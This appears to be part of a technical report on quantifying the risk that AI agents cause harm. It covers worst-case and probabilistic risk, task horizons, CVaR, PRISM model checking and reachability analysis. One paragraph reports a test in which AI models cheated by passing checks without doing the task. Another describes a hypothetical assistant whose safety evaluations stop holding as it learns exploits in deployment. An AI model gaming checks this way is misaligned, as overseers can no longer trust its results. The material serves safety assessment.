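Computing the highest risk requires knowing only what the agent is permitted to do, not how it behaves. This makes it suitable for an agent that nobody has tested, or one that might deliberately choose the worst action. It can also be used to measure how much a restriction reduces risk. If the company removes the agent's permission to send unredacted data, the highest risk falls from 0.10 to 0.025. But worst-case assumptions can rule out nearly every action. Heck and colleagues built one filter assuming the worst behaviour on the paths it does not observe and another assuming the best. In their experiments, the pessimistic filter permitted the same actions as a classical filter that allows no risk, while the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

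A probability measured for one policy no longer applies when somebody replaces the model. The security company Gray Swan tested different AI models on the same 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated, for example by passing a check without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the scenarios were the same, the differences come from the agents. A company that measured its risk with the first of these models and then switched to the last could underestimate that risk by a factor of nearly 80.

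The reported probability can become outdated even if nobody replaces any part of the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some of them are security researchers with legitimate questions. The assistant learns how to exploit vulnerabilities from these conversations, so its test results no longer describe the model in use.

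The lowest and highest risks stay the same when the model changes only if the transition probabilities do. In the office, the 2% rate at which redactions miss something may depend on the agent's skill. If a less skilled model missed something 10% of the time, and finished harmlessly correspondingly less often, the lowest risk from Start would rise to 0.02 and the highest to 0.125, and redacting would become the more dangerous choice in Holding.

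### When chance becomes an opponent

All these figures treat what happens to the agent as random. Control engineers often drop the probabilities and assume that an adversary picks the worst possible disturbance at every step. They then ask whether any policy can keep the system out of the unsafe states whatever the adversary does. For the office, the answer is no, and it would still be no if redaction missed something only once in a million attempts.

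This verdict is most useful when there is a real opponent, or when engineers know the limits of a disturbance but not its probabilities, such as when they know only the maximum speed of wind gusts. Otherwise it may be too strict to act on. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that refuses every risk and so may find no path through the rubble.

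Many systems are subject to both chance and an opponent's choices. Suppose an outsider sends the office agent its requests and always picks one whose public file contains something confidential. Reading the public file then always leads to Holding, and the lowest achievable risk rises from 0.005 to 0.025. Redaction still fails by chance, so the answer is still a probability. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025) study this mixture in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*. One of their examples is a water tank with random rainfall and a monthly demand that can be anything between two limits. They find the worst-case probability that the tank runs dry within six months by assuming the highest demand throughout, and the worst-case probability that it overflows by assuming the lowest.

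For example, suppose the tank starts with 10 units, monthly rainfall is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and monthly demand is between 4 and 6. The tank has at least a 5% chance of running dry if demand is 6 every month, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance if demand is always 5. An adversary who also controlled the rain could empty the tank at once, because a normal distribution has no lower limit.

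The transition probabilities may be uncertain, in which case the probability of harm is a range. Brorholt and colleagues describe an action whose chance of leading to harm is between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A cautious filter uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% and allows it, which lets a learning agent collect data that would narrow the range. An assessor who reports "the worst case" should therefore specify whether it covers the agent's choices, the disturbances, or errors in the estimated probabilities.

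### Over how many steps

If each step carries a 0.001 chance of harm, the risk over H steps is 1 − 0.999^H. That is 1% over 10 steps, 9.5% over 100, 63% over 1,000 and 99.3% over 5,000. All four figures describe the same system, so a risk figure means little without its horizon.

Converting a probability from one horizon to another requires an assumption about the hazard, which is the chance of harm at the next step if none has happened yet. The simplest assumption is that the hazard is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this roughly fitted data on software tasks from the research organisation METR. In that data, a failure is an unfinished task and a task's length is the time a human needs for it, but the mathematics is the same. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that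 completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks.

Ord later changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In it, the chance of getting through t steps is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. The table takes a system with a risk of 10% over 100 steps and converts that figure to other horizons:

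| Hazard | Risk over 1 step | Risk over 100 steps | Risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| falling (k = 0.6) | 0.66% | 10% | 34% |
| constant (k = 1) | 0.11% | 10% | 65% |
| rising (k = 2) | 0.001% | 10% | over 99.9% |

Even the fitted curve may mislead. Suppose half of all tasks are harmless and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.01 per step. The average hazard is 0.005 at first. After 100 steps, harm has ended most of the dangerous runs, and the average hazard among the surviving runs is about 0.0027. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when k is below 1, as in Hamilton's fits, curves of success against task length cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

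Zhao's remedy is to run the same task repeatedly. If the hazard within a task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much danger as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both succeed equals the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls within a task, two fresh starts are more dangerous than one long run, so the chance that both succeed is lower than the two-hour success rate. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five frontier models in an earlier release of the data, the test rejected the hypothesis that the average hazard was constant or falling. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human task times. These results also assume that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm.

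Removing the time limit avoids these conversions, but the resulting probability is informative only if the system can stay safe forever, as the office agent does once it reaches Done. Otherwise the risk is 1, as in Dhodapkar and Pishori's model. If the risk is 1 under every policy, it can't be used to rank the policies.

Walking robots have the same problem. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) simulates walkers on ground whose slope varies randomly from step to step. Even with slight variation, the probability of a fall tends to 1 over unlimited time, so the paper compares walkers by their average number of steps before a fall. *Stochastic stability analysis of legged locomotion using unscented transformation* (2022) compares controllers in the same way. Two walkers with constant hazards of 0.001 and 0.0001 per step average 1,000 and 10,000 steps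 before a fall, although the risk over unlimited time is 1 for both.

But an average doesn't show how many failures happen early. A walker with a constant hazard that averages 1,000 steps before falling has a 39% chance of falling within 500. A second walker falls on its first step in one run out of ten and lasts 1,111 steps in the rest. It also averages 1,000 steps, but its chance of falling within 500 is 10%.

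The best horizon is usually the period that the decision covers, such as one request, one flight or the time until the next inspection. The choice can change whether a system seems safe enough. If the office agent has a 0.005 risk of a leak per request and handles 200 independent requests a day, it has a 63% chance of at least one leak per day. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan makes the same point about cheating: agents have many opportunities to cheat each day, so low rates add up.

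The horizon must also be long enough for the harm to occur, because a short one can make a policy that only delays harm look good. From the gas turbine's irrecoverable state, the controller can postpone damage until the third step, so the lowest achievable risk is 0 over two steps and 1 over three.

Filters that repeatedly look a few steps ahead can also mislead because small risks accumulate over a long run. If an agent has a 1% risk in each successive block of 10 steps, its risk over 1,000 steps is 63%. Brorholt and colleagues note that their filter doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken, so its limit applies to the next h steps, not the whole run.

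### How bad the harm is

For readers who care about the size of the harm, the usual alternative is Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Let Z be the size of the harm in a run and α the fraction of runs to average over. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* gives the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over t of [ t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α ].

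At α = 1 this is the ordinary average over all runs, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the two tank controllers compared earlier, it gives:

| Runs averaged | 1 cm on 10% of runs | 1 m on 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| all (α = 1) | 0.1 cm | 1 cm |
| worst 10% | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| worst 5% | 1 cm | 20 cm |
| worst 1% | 1 cm | 100 cm |

The 20 centimetres in the third row is the average of the 1% of runs that overflow by a metre and another 4% that don't overflow. A related measure, Value-at-Risk, gives only the cutoff where the worst 5% of runs begins. It is 1 centimetre for the first controller and 0 for the second, so the controller with the metre-high floods looks better. Akella and colleagues add that Value-at-Risk can be a poor measure of combined risks. If two independent tanks each overflow by a metre 4% of the time, each has a 5% Value-at-Risk of 0, but the Value-at-Risk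 of their total overflow is 1 metre. The CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

If harm is binary, CVaR adds no information beyond the probability of harm. If Z is 1 when the agent leaks and 0 otherwise, and a leak has probability p, then CVaR is p/α, or 1 if p is larger than α. CVaR becomes useful when harm is measured by degree.

The 2019 paper builds "risk-sensitive safe sets" from this measure. Let g(x) be negative inside the allowed region and zero or positive outside it. For a pond that must stay below 5 feet, g(x) can be the water level minus 5. Z is the largest value of g along the path. The safe set for a fraction α and a level r contains every starting state from which some policy can make CVaR_α(Z) at most r. Lowering either α or r makes the set smaller. Moving α from 1 towards 0 shifts the measure from the average outcome to the worst case without changing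 the model.

With r = 0, membership guarantees that some policy keeps the probability of leaving the allowed region at or below α, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a pond overflows by 1 foot on 1% of runs and peaks 0.1 feet below the limit on the next-worst 4%. The average of the worst 5% is (0.01 × 1 − 0.04 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 0.12 feet. This is above 0, so the pond fails the test at α = 0.05, even though it overflows on only 1% of runs.

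The paper's example is a stormwater pond with a single valve, simulated in 48 steps over a four-hour storm. Even when the pond starts empty, the CVaR of its overflow is at least 0.25 feet for most values of α, which suggests the pond is too small. A designer can act on this result more easily than on the probability of overflow alone.

CVaR is harder to compute than a probability because the worst 5% of all runs may include many of the runs through one state and none of the runs through another. The paper's algorithm depends on an unproved conjecture about how to divide that 5% at each step, and it adapts an earlier method that does not always work. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) constructs a case in which the earlier method predicts a CVaR return of 100 for an action whose true value is 0. The method also searches for a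 single policy that is best for every starting α, and Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that some MDPs have no such policy. The pond is an easier test because its best policy is known (keep the valve open) and simulation can check the results. For other systems, Chapman and colleagues later derived a guaranteed upper bound on CVaR, and *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) solves the original problem without the conjecture.

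### When an average is not a probability

CVaR weights outcomes by how likely they are. Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *PRREACH*, use a different kind of average to assess drones that develop a fault or meet strong wind. They begin with a fair criticism of an existing framework, which averages risk over the whole area, including places the drone can't reach. Their method first computes the reach set R(k), which contains every state the drone could be in at step k. A hazard map λ(x) then gives the danger at each state. The risk at step k is

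p(k) = (the integral of λ(x) over R(k)) / (the volume of R(k)),

and the risk of the flight is 1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(T)).

Dividing by the volume gives every reachable state the same weight. Suppose a drone could be anywhere along 100 metres of street, and a crowd fills the last 10 metres. If λ is 1 where the crowd is and 0 elsewhere, p(k) is 0.10, however the drone's position is distributed. But the probability that the drone is over the crowd is only about 0.4% if its position is roughly normal around the middle of the street with a standard deviation of 15 metres, and could be over 50% if a steady wind usually blows it to the far end.

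p(k) can also fall as uncertainty grows. If stronger gusts could carry the drone over another 100 metres of empty river, p(k) falls to 0.05, although the crowd may be in just as much danger. Fronda and colleagues adjust the drone's controller until p(k) is low enough, and an optimiser could achieve that by spreading the reach set over empty ground.

Multiplying across steps causes a separate error. Suppose the drone hovers over the crowd throughout 10% of flights and never goes near it on the rest. The true probability of being over the crowd at some point is 10%. With p(k) = 0.10 at each of 25 steps, the formula gives 93%, and dividing the same flight into 50 steps raises this to 99.5%. The formula treats the drone's position at each step as an independent draw from the reach set, but a drone that is over the crowd now will probably still be there a moment later.

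Fronda and colleagues use maps of population and building density in Philadelphia as their λ. Density is related to the chance of hitting someone but does not measure it. In one example, their controller lowers the risk figure from 0.79 to 0.61. If this figure were the probability of hitting someone, the drone would still do so on about three flights in five. The figure makes more sense as an index of how much of the reachable space lies over crowded areas. Across 100 simulated flights in wind, recomputing the controller mid-flight cut the index for people by 53% on average, and the drone finished closer to its target.

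To turn the index into a probability, an assessor would need the chance of a collision at each state, weighted by how likely the drone is to be there given that it has not already crashed. The weights require a probability distribution for the wind and the starting position, but PRREACH uses only their possible ranges. Without that distribution, the largest value of λ in the reach set at a given step is still an upper bound on the risk at that step, provided λ is a true collision probability.

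## Calculating the risk in a finite model

The office agent has only four policies worth comparing, so a person can check them one at a time. An agent with two actions in each of 30 states has about a billion policies. Programs therefore work state by state instead of listing policies. They first find the states whose risk is exactly 0 or exactly 1, which takes no arithmetic, and then solve equations for the risk of the remaining states.

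### Risks of exactly 0 or 1

Whether a state's risk is zero depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. To find the states with zero risk under every policy, we start with the set {Leaked} and repeatedly add every state that has an action with some chance of leading into the set. When no more states can be added, the states left outside are the ones we want. In the office example, the first round adds Holding and the second adds Start. Done is never added, so its risk is 0 whatever the agent does.

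Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give this search and three variants in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. One variant adds a state to the set only if all its actions might lead into the set. The states never added are those from which at least one policy has zero risk. In the office the result is the same as before, because both actions in Holding can leak. If the agent could decline a request in Holding, neither Holding nor Start would be added, and both would have a lowest risk of 0.

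Another variant finds the states where even the best policy has a risk of 1. It starts with the set of states whose lowest risk is above 0 and repeatedly removes any state with an action that may lead outside the set. The first round removes Holding and Start, because each has an action that may lead to Done, and only Leaked remains. In a model of the car heading for a pedestrian, the irrecoverable states would remain too.

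Without the graph search, the later equations can have more than one solution. Suppose the agent could also wait in Holding, which leaves the state unchanged. If it always waits, the equation for its risk is x = x, which every number satisfies. The search gives the correct risk, 0, because no path leads from Holding to Leaked under that policy.

A computed risk of exactly 0 is only as reliable as the transition probabilities that the model sets to 0. If the office software attached the wrong file to one finished answer in a million, Done would have a small positive risk, but the search would still return 0 if the modeller had left that transition out because nobody had seen it happen.

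### Solving for the states in between

For a fixed policy, each remaining state gives one linear equation. If the office agent redacts every time, the risk x of Holding satisfies

x = 0.02 + 0.2x,

so x = 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025.

With several states it helps to use matrices. Let Q contain the probabilities of moving between the undecided states, and let r list each state's probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The risks then satisfy x = r + Qx, which gives

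x = Nr, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. N is called the fundamental matrix. It also equals I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …, so each entry is the average number of visits to one state when the system starts in another.

From Start, the agent that reads the public file and tosses a coin in Holding visits Holding 0.222 times on average. From Holding, it averages 1.111 visits, including the current one. Each visit has a 0.06 chance of leaking immediately, so the risk is 0.222 × 0.06 = 0.013 from Start and 1.111 × 0.06 = 0.067 from Holding, as before. Preventing every return to Holding would only cut the visits from 1.111 to 1, so the company would do better to make each visit less dangerous.

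When the policy is not fixed, the lowest risk of each undecided state satisfies

x(s) = the minimum, over the available actions a, of the sum over s′ of Pr(s′ given s and a) × x(s′).

Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an equation for the highest risk. This equation can have several solutions, and Forejt and colleagues note that the smallest is the correct one.

Value iteration solves these equations by repeated substitution. It gives unsafe states a value of 1 and all others 0, then recalculates every undecided state from the previous round's values. For the office:

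| Round | Holding, lowest | Start, lowest | Holding, highest | Start, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.0248 | 0.0048 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| exact | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The values in round n are the lowest and highest risks within n steps. Computing the risk over a fixed horizon H therefore takes exactly H rounds, and stopping there adds no error. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same recursion for neural-network controllers, after grouping their continuous states into finitely many regions.

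Linear programming finds the unlimited-horizon answer directly. For the lowest risks in the office, it maximises x(Start) + x(Holding) subject to

- x(Holding) ≤ 0.1 and x(Holding) ≤ 0.02 + 0.2 × x(Holding)
- x(Start) ≤ 0.2 × x(Holding) and x(Start) ≤ x(Holding).

The program finds the lowest risks by maximising the sum of the states' values. Each action sets an upper limit on the value of its state, and the largest values that satisfy all the limits are the lowest risks, 0.025 and 0.005. To find the highest risks, the program minimises the sum and reverses the inequalities.

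Policy iteration starts from any policy and switches actions wherever a switch lowers the risk. Suppose the agent reads the full record and always sends, so both risks are 0.10. Redacting once in Holding and then returning to that policy would give a risk of 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04, so the algorithm switches to redacting. It also switches to reading the public file, which would lower the risk at that choice to 0.02. The new policy has a risk of 0.025 in Holding and 0.005 where the agent chooses what to read. No further switch lowers either risk, so the algorithm stops after evaluating two of the four policies.

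Forejt and colleagues timed these methods on standard test models. Value iteration took 17 seconds and 345 rounds on a model with 1.87 million states, but more than ten minutes and 90,861 rounds on one with 166,000. Linear programming could not handle models of this size. Policy iteration examined few policies but was never faster than a variant of value iteration that uses each new value as soon as it is available.

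### Reading off the safe set

Once the risk of every state is known, finding the safe set takes one comparison per state, between its risk and the limit. With a limit of 0.05, the safe set contains Start, Holding and Done. Lowering the limit to 0.01 removes Holding, as before.

These sets describe what the agent could achieve. If its actual policy is to read the public file and toss a coin in Holding, only Start and Done are within the 0.05 limit, and only Done is within the 0.01 limit. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) defines one set of states from which some policy meets the requirement and another from which every policy does. In the office, Done is the only state that is within either limit whatever policy the agent follows.

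An agent can leave the safe set without breaking the limit it started with. Start is in the safe set at 0.01, but one run in five goes from Start to Holding, which is outside the set. The risk of 0.005 at Start already includes those runs. If the company wants the risk to stay below 0.01 throughout a run, and not only when the request arrives, it needs a stricter rule.

### Asking a model checker

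PRISM is a widely used probabilistic model checker. The user describes the model in PRISM's own language, labels the unsafe states and types a query. For the probability of never leaking, the query is

`P=? [ G !"leaked" ]`

where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not". The answer is 1 minus the risk, which is the result of `P=? [ F "leaked" ]`, where F means "eventually". As PRISM's documentation explains, the program first runs the graph searches and then solves for the remaining states. It uses iterative methods because direct ones, such as Gaussian elimination, scale badly. For the coin-tossing agent that reads the public file, the answer is 0.987.

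If the model leaves the choice of actions open, the user has to ask for `Pmin` or `Pmax`. The two are easy to mix up in a "never" query, because the highest probability of staying safe corresponds to the lowest risk. Schmid and Lygeros prove this for systems with a finite horizon. From Start, `Pmax=? [ G !"leaked" ]` gives 0.995, and the same query with `Pmin` gives 0.90.

The queries come from the logic PCTL. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) credits it to Hansson and Jonsson, who took an older logic that could say "on every path" or "on some path" and put a probability in place of those phrases. The formula for a limit of 0.05 on the risk of a leak is

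`P<=0.05 [ F "leaked" ]`

According to *The P operator*, a page of the PRISM manual, this formula is true in a state only if every policy meets the bound. It is therefore false in Start, where the worst policy has a risk of 0.10. A designer who wants to know whether the agent could meet the bound can compute `Pmin=? [ F "leaked" ]` instead, which gives 0.005.

Because a PCTL formula is true or false in each state, it can serve as a label inside another formula. For example,

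`P=? [ F P>0.05 [ F "leaked" ] ]`

gives the probability of ever entering a state whose risk is above 0.05. For the coin-tossing agent that reads the public file it is 0.2, the chance of reaching Holding. A step limit can go after the F, so `F<=10 "leaked"` means a leak within ten steps.

### Iteration stopped too early

With no fixed horizon, value iteration needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold ε between rounds. But Forejt and colleagues warn that a small change doesn't mean the values are close to the true answer. Since the values rise from 0, stopping early underestimates the risk.

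Suppose an agent watches a mailbox. At each step it has a 2 in a million chance of leaking something and a 98 in a million chance of finishing harmlessly. A run lasts 10,000 steps on average, and 2% of runs end in a leak. If ε is one in a million, value iteration stops after about 6,900 rounds and gives a risk of 0.01, half the true risk of 0.02. In a model like this, the error is roughly ε times the average length of a run.

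This has happened with real tools. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and a similar program, Storm, on a small model whose correct answer was 0.75. With ε set to one in a million, both returned 0.7248. Reducing ε a hundredfold gave 0.7497. A user who didn't already know the answer could not have told how far off either result was.

PRISM's *Solution methods and options* still lists value iteration as the default for MDPs, with a threshold of one in a million. By default the threshold applies to the relative change, which is safer when risks are small. On the mailbox model, the relative change would still be too large when PRISM reached its limit of 10,000 rounds, so it would report an error, which is better than returning a wrong figure.

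Interval iteration fixes the problem by running a second calculation from above. It gives the undecided states a value of 1 at the start, and the true risk always lies between the two results. For Holding with redaction every time:

| Round | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.0248 | 0.0328 |

After three rounds, the risk is certainly below 0.05. If the limit were 0.03, the program would need another round to decide whether the risk is below it. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) argues that a checker should answer "unknown" when the limit lies between the bounds.

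The calculation that approaches the risk from above can get stuck if the agent can stay somewhere forever. If the agent may wait in Holding, the estimate of the highest risk there starts at 1, and waiting keeps it at 1 in every round, although the true figure is 0.10. Programs avoid this by finding each group of states where the agent could remain forever, merging the group into one state, and keeping only the actions that lead out.

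Popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade before *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The rule can be slow, taking about 300,000 rounds on a small model from Quatmann and Katoen. Quatmann and Katoen's method also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps, and uses it to compute tighter bounds. It needed far fewer rounds on many practical models and was about 20% faster on average.

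Even a sound algorithm can give a wrong answer if the software has a bug or rounds numbers badly. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) therefore have Storm produce a certificate that a separate, formally verified program can check. To check an upper bound, the program runs one round of value iteration on the values in the certificate. If none of them increases, they are all valid upper bounds.

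Suppose somebody claims that the lowest risks are at most 0.03 in Holding and 0.006 in Start. One round gives 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.026 for Holding and 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 for Start. Neither is higher than the claimed figure, so the claim is correct. A claim of 0.024 for Holding fails because the round raises it to 0.0248. An assessor can check a supplier's figure this way without trusting or running the supplier's software, but still has to trust the model.

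### Too many states

Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, so a full table of the transition probabilities for one action would have about a trillion entries and take up almost 9 terabytes. Most entries are zero, though. If each state has ten possible successors, the program needs to store only about ten million entries, which fit on an ordinary laptop.

With 40 facts, there are about a trillion states, and storing one risk figure for each would take almost 9 terabytes. The fundamental matrix N becomes impractical with far fewer facts, since it can have a non-zero entry for almost every pair of states even when Q is mostly zeros. Programs therefore solve for the risks without calculating N.

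PRISM can save memory by storing a model as a decision diagram, which tests one fact at a time and stores identical branches only once. This works well for regular models, such as a model of several identical machines. But PRISM's *Computation engines* explains that the default engine uses diagrams only for the model and keeps the risk figures in ordinary arrays, so a model with 40 facts could still need too much memory. The modeller may have to drop some facts, which could merge states that differ in how dangerous they are.

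### Probabilities known only as ranges

A designer who has watched 200 redactions doesn't know that exactly 2% of them miss something. PRISM therefore also accepts ranges, which its manual recommends for probabilities estimated from data. Suppose that redacting in Holding leads

- to Done with probability 0.70 to 0.85
- back to Holding with probability 0.10 to 0.30
- to Leaked with probability 0.01 to 0.04.

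To find the worst case, we first give each outcome its minimum probability. These minimums add up to 0.81, and we assign the remaining 0.19 to the most dangerous outcomes first. Leaked gets 0.03, which brings it to its maximum of 0.04, and Holding gets the other 0.16, which brings it to 0.26. Holding can't also reach its maximum of 0.30, because that would leave only 0.66 for Done, whose minimum is 0.70. The worst-case risk then satisfies x = 0.04 + 0.26x, so x = 0.054. Assigning the 0.19 to the safest outcomes first gives a best-case risk of 0.012.

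If the company judges by the worst case, Holding is no longer in the safe set at 0.05. Start has a worst-case risk of 0.2 × 0.054 = 0.0108, so it narrowly drops out of the safe set at 0.01. With only the single estimate of 0.025 for Holding, the company would have missed both changes.

In a larger model, the program shares out the probability again in every round of value iteration, because the most dangerous outcome depends on the current risk figures. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey the more general robust MDPs, which allow other kinds of uncertainty about the probabilities and can be solved by extending value iteration in the same way. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes queries that optimise over both the policy and the uncertain probabilities. `Pminmax=? [ F "leaked" ]` finds the policy with the lowest risk when the probabilities take their worst values, and `Pminmin` does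 the same for their best values.

The worst case may be too pessimistic if the same unknown affects several states. Suppose an agent has two ways to redact, one that works better on long documents and one that works better on short ones, and nobody knows the mix of documents. A calculation that treats the ranges separately may combine mostly short documents in one state with mostly long ones in another. The result is still a valid upper bound if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, but it may be based on a combination that could never occur.

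## Finding safe sets when the state varies continuously

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall. On a dry road it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. On a wet road it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared and needs 40 metres. At 30 metres from the wall, the car's state is irrecoverable in the worst case, because even full braking fails if the road is wet. But if the road is wet with probability 0.1, the lowest achievable risk is only 0.1. The same reasoning covers every other distance at this speed:

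| Distance to the wall | Worst case | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|
| over 40 metres | safe | 0 |
| 25 to 40 metres | irrecoverable | 0.1 |
| under 25 metres | irrecoverable | 1 |

The safe set at this speed begins at 40 metres when the risk limit is 0.05 and at 25 metres when it is 0.2.

The stopping-distance formula makes this example easy, but most systems have no such formula. The state-by-state methods for finite models don't apply directly either, because distance and speed can take infinitely many values. Control engineers instead look for a function defined over the whole continuous space, and approximate it when they can't calculate it exactly.

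### The margin left by the best action

For the worst case, the standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain in a tutorial. The designer starts with a margin function l(x), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the car, l can be the distance to the wall. The safety value function V(x) is then the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from x onwards. It satisfies

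V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of V(next state) }.

The smallest margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the smallest future margin, and the agent chooses the action that makes that future margin as large as possible.

On a dry road, V is the distance minus the stopping distance, or d − v²/16. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, V is 5, so the car can stop 5 metres short of the wall. We can check the equation over a one-second step. With full braking, the car ends the step 14 metres from the wall at 12 metres per second, and V = 14 − 9 = 5. Without braking, it ends 10 metres away, still at 20 metres per second, and V = 10 − 25 = −15. Braking gives the larger value, and the present margin is 30, so the equation gives min{30, 5} = 5, which matches V at the start of the step.

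The sign of V shows whether the car can still avoid the unsafe set from a given state. The action that achieves the maximum is the escape manoeuvre, here full braking. One calculation therefore produces both the safe set and a controller that keeps the system inside it. Bansal and colleagues describe this approach as replacing the yes-or-no question of whether the system will reach the unsafe set with the question of how close it will come, which standard optimisation methods can handle.

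As the time step shrinks to zero, the equation becomes a partial differential equation for V(x, t), where t is the time and T is the end of the horizon:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over actions of ∇V · f(x, action), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes and ∇V lists the slope of V in each direction, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the car moves. For the car braking at b, this rate is −v + vb/8. It is zero at full braking (b = 8) and −20 metres per second if the car doesn't brake. A driver who has 5 metres to spare and doesn't brake therefore has a quarter of a second before the state becomes irrecoverable. Reinforcement learning uses a discounted version of the safety equation, and the state can be a learned summary of images instead of a distance and a speed.

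A backward reachable set contains the states from which the system will be unsafe at exactly the end of the horizon, and a backward reachable tube contains those from which it will be unsafe at any time up to then. Bansal and colleagues use the example of a rule that aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. Two aircraft on crossing courses might be four miles apart after two minutes, which breaks the rule, and twenty miles apart after five. A five-minute tube includes this violation, but a five-minute set could miss it. Risk is about whether harm happens at any time within the horizon, so measuring it requires the tube. In the equation, taking the minimum with l(x) preserves a violation that happens before the end.

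### Adding an opponent

To include wind, slippery roads or other drivers, engineers add a disturbance that tries to make the margin as small as possible:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions of the min over disturbances of V(next state) }.

If the disturbance can set the car's maximum braking anywhere between 5 and 8, the worst case is always 5. At 30 metres, V is then 30 − 40 = −10, so the car needs 10 more metres to stop.

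The order of the maximum and the minimum lets the disturbance depend on the action. Wind doesn't actually depend on what the pilot does, but as Bansal and colleagues explain, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for whatever the pilot does, and a guarantee has to cover it. For example, suppose a car has to pass a dog on the left or the right, and the dog may step to either side. In the worst case the car hits the dog whichever side it takes, but if the dog is equally likely to step either way, the risk is 0.5.

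A standard test problem has two vehicles moving at the same constant speed, one steering to cause a collision and the other to avoid it. Describing both vehicles' positions and headings takes six numbers, but only their relative position and heading affect whether they collide, so three numbers are enough. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) tests its solver on this problem because it is one of the few whose solution engineers can compute almost exactly.

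### When the grid is too large

The traditional solver stores V at the points of a grid. With 100 points in each dimension, the car with its distance and speed needs 10,000 points, and the two vehicles need a million. Keeping all six numbers for the two vehicles would require 10¹² points, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five dimensions. Researchers have tried seven with a very coarse grid, but numerical errors built up quickly.

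Engineers can split some systems into smaller parts and solve each one separately. With several vehicles, for instance, they can compute the dangerous states for each pair and combine them, but this can miss some dangers. A car might avoid a vehicle on its left by swerving right, or one on its right by swerving left, but be unable to avoid both at once. Faster hardware also helps, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that runs in real time on a robot. But each extra dimension still multiplies the number of grid points by 100.

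DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and estimates V. Nobody has the correct values of V to train it on, so Bansal and Tomlin train the network to satisfy the partial differential equation. At randomly chosen states and times, they measure how far its left-hand side is from zero and adjust the network to reduce this error. They also penalise any difference between V and l at the end of the horizon. Without this penalty, the network could learn a constant value such as −1,000, which satisfies the equation if every margin is above −1,000 but labels every state as lost.

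Training starts at the end of the horizon, where the correct answer is l, and gradually moves to earlier times. The network uses sine functions instead of the more common ReLU units because both the equation and the escape manoeuvre depend on the slopes of V. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so its slopes are constant within each piece and jump between them.

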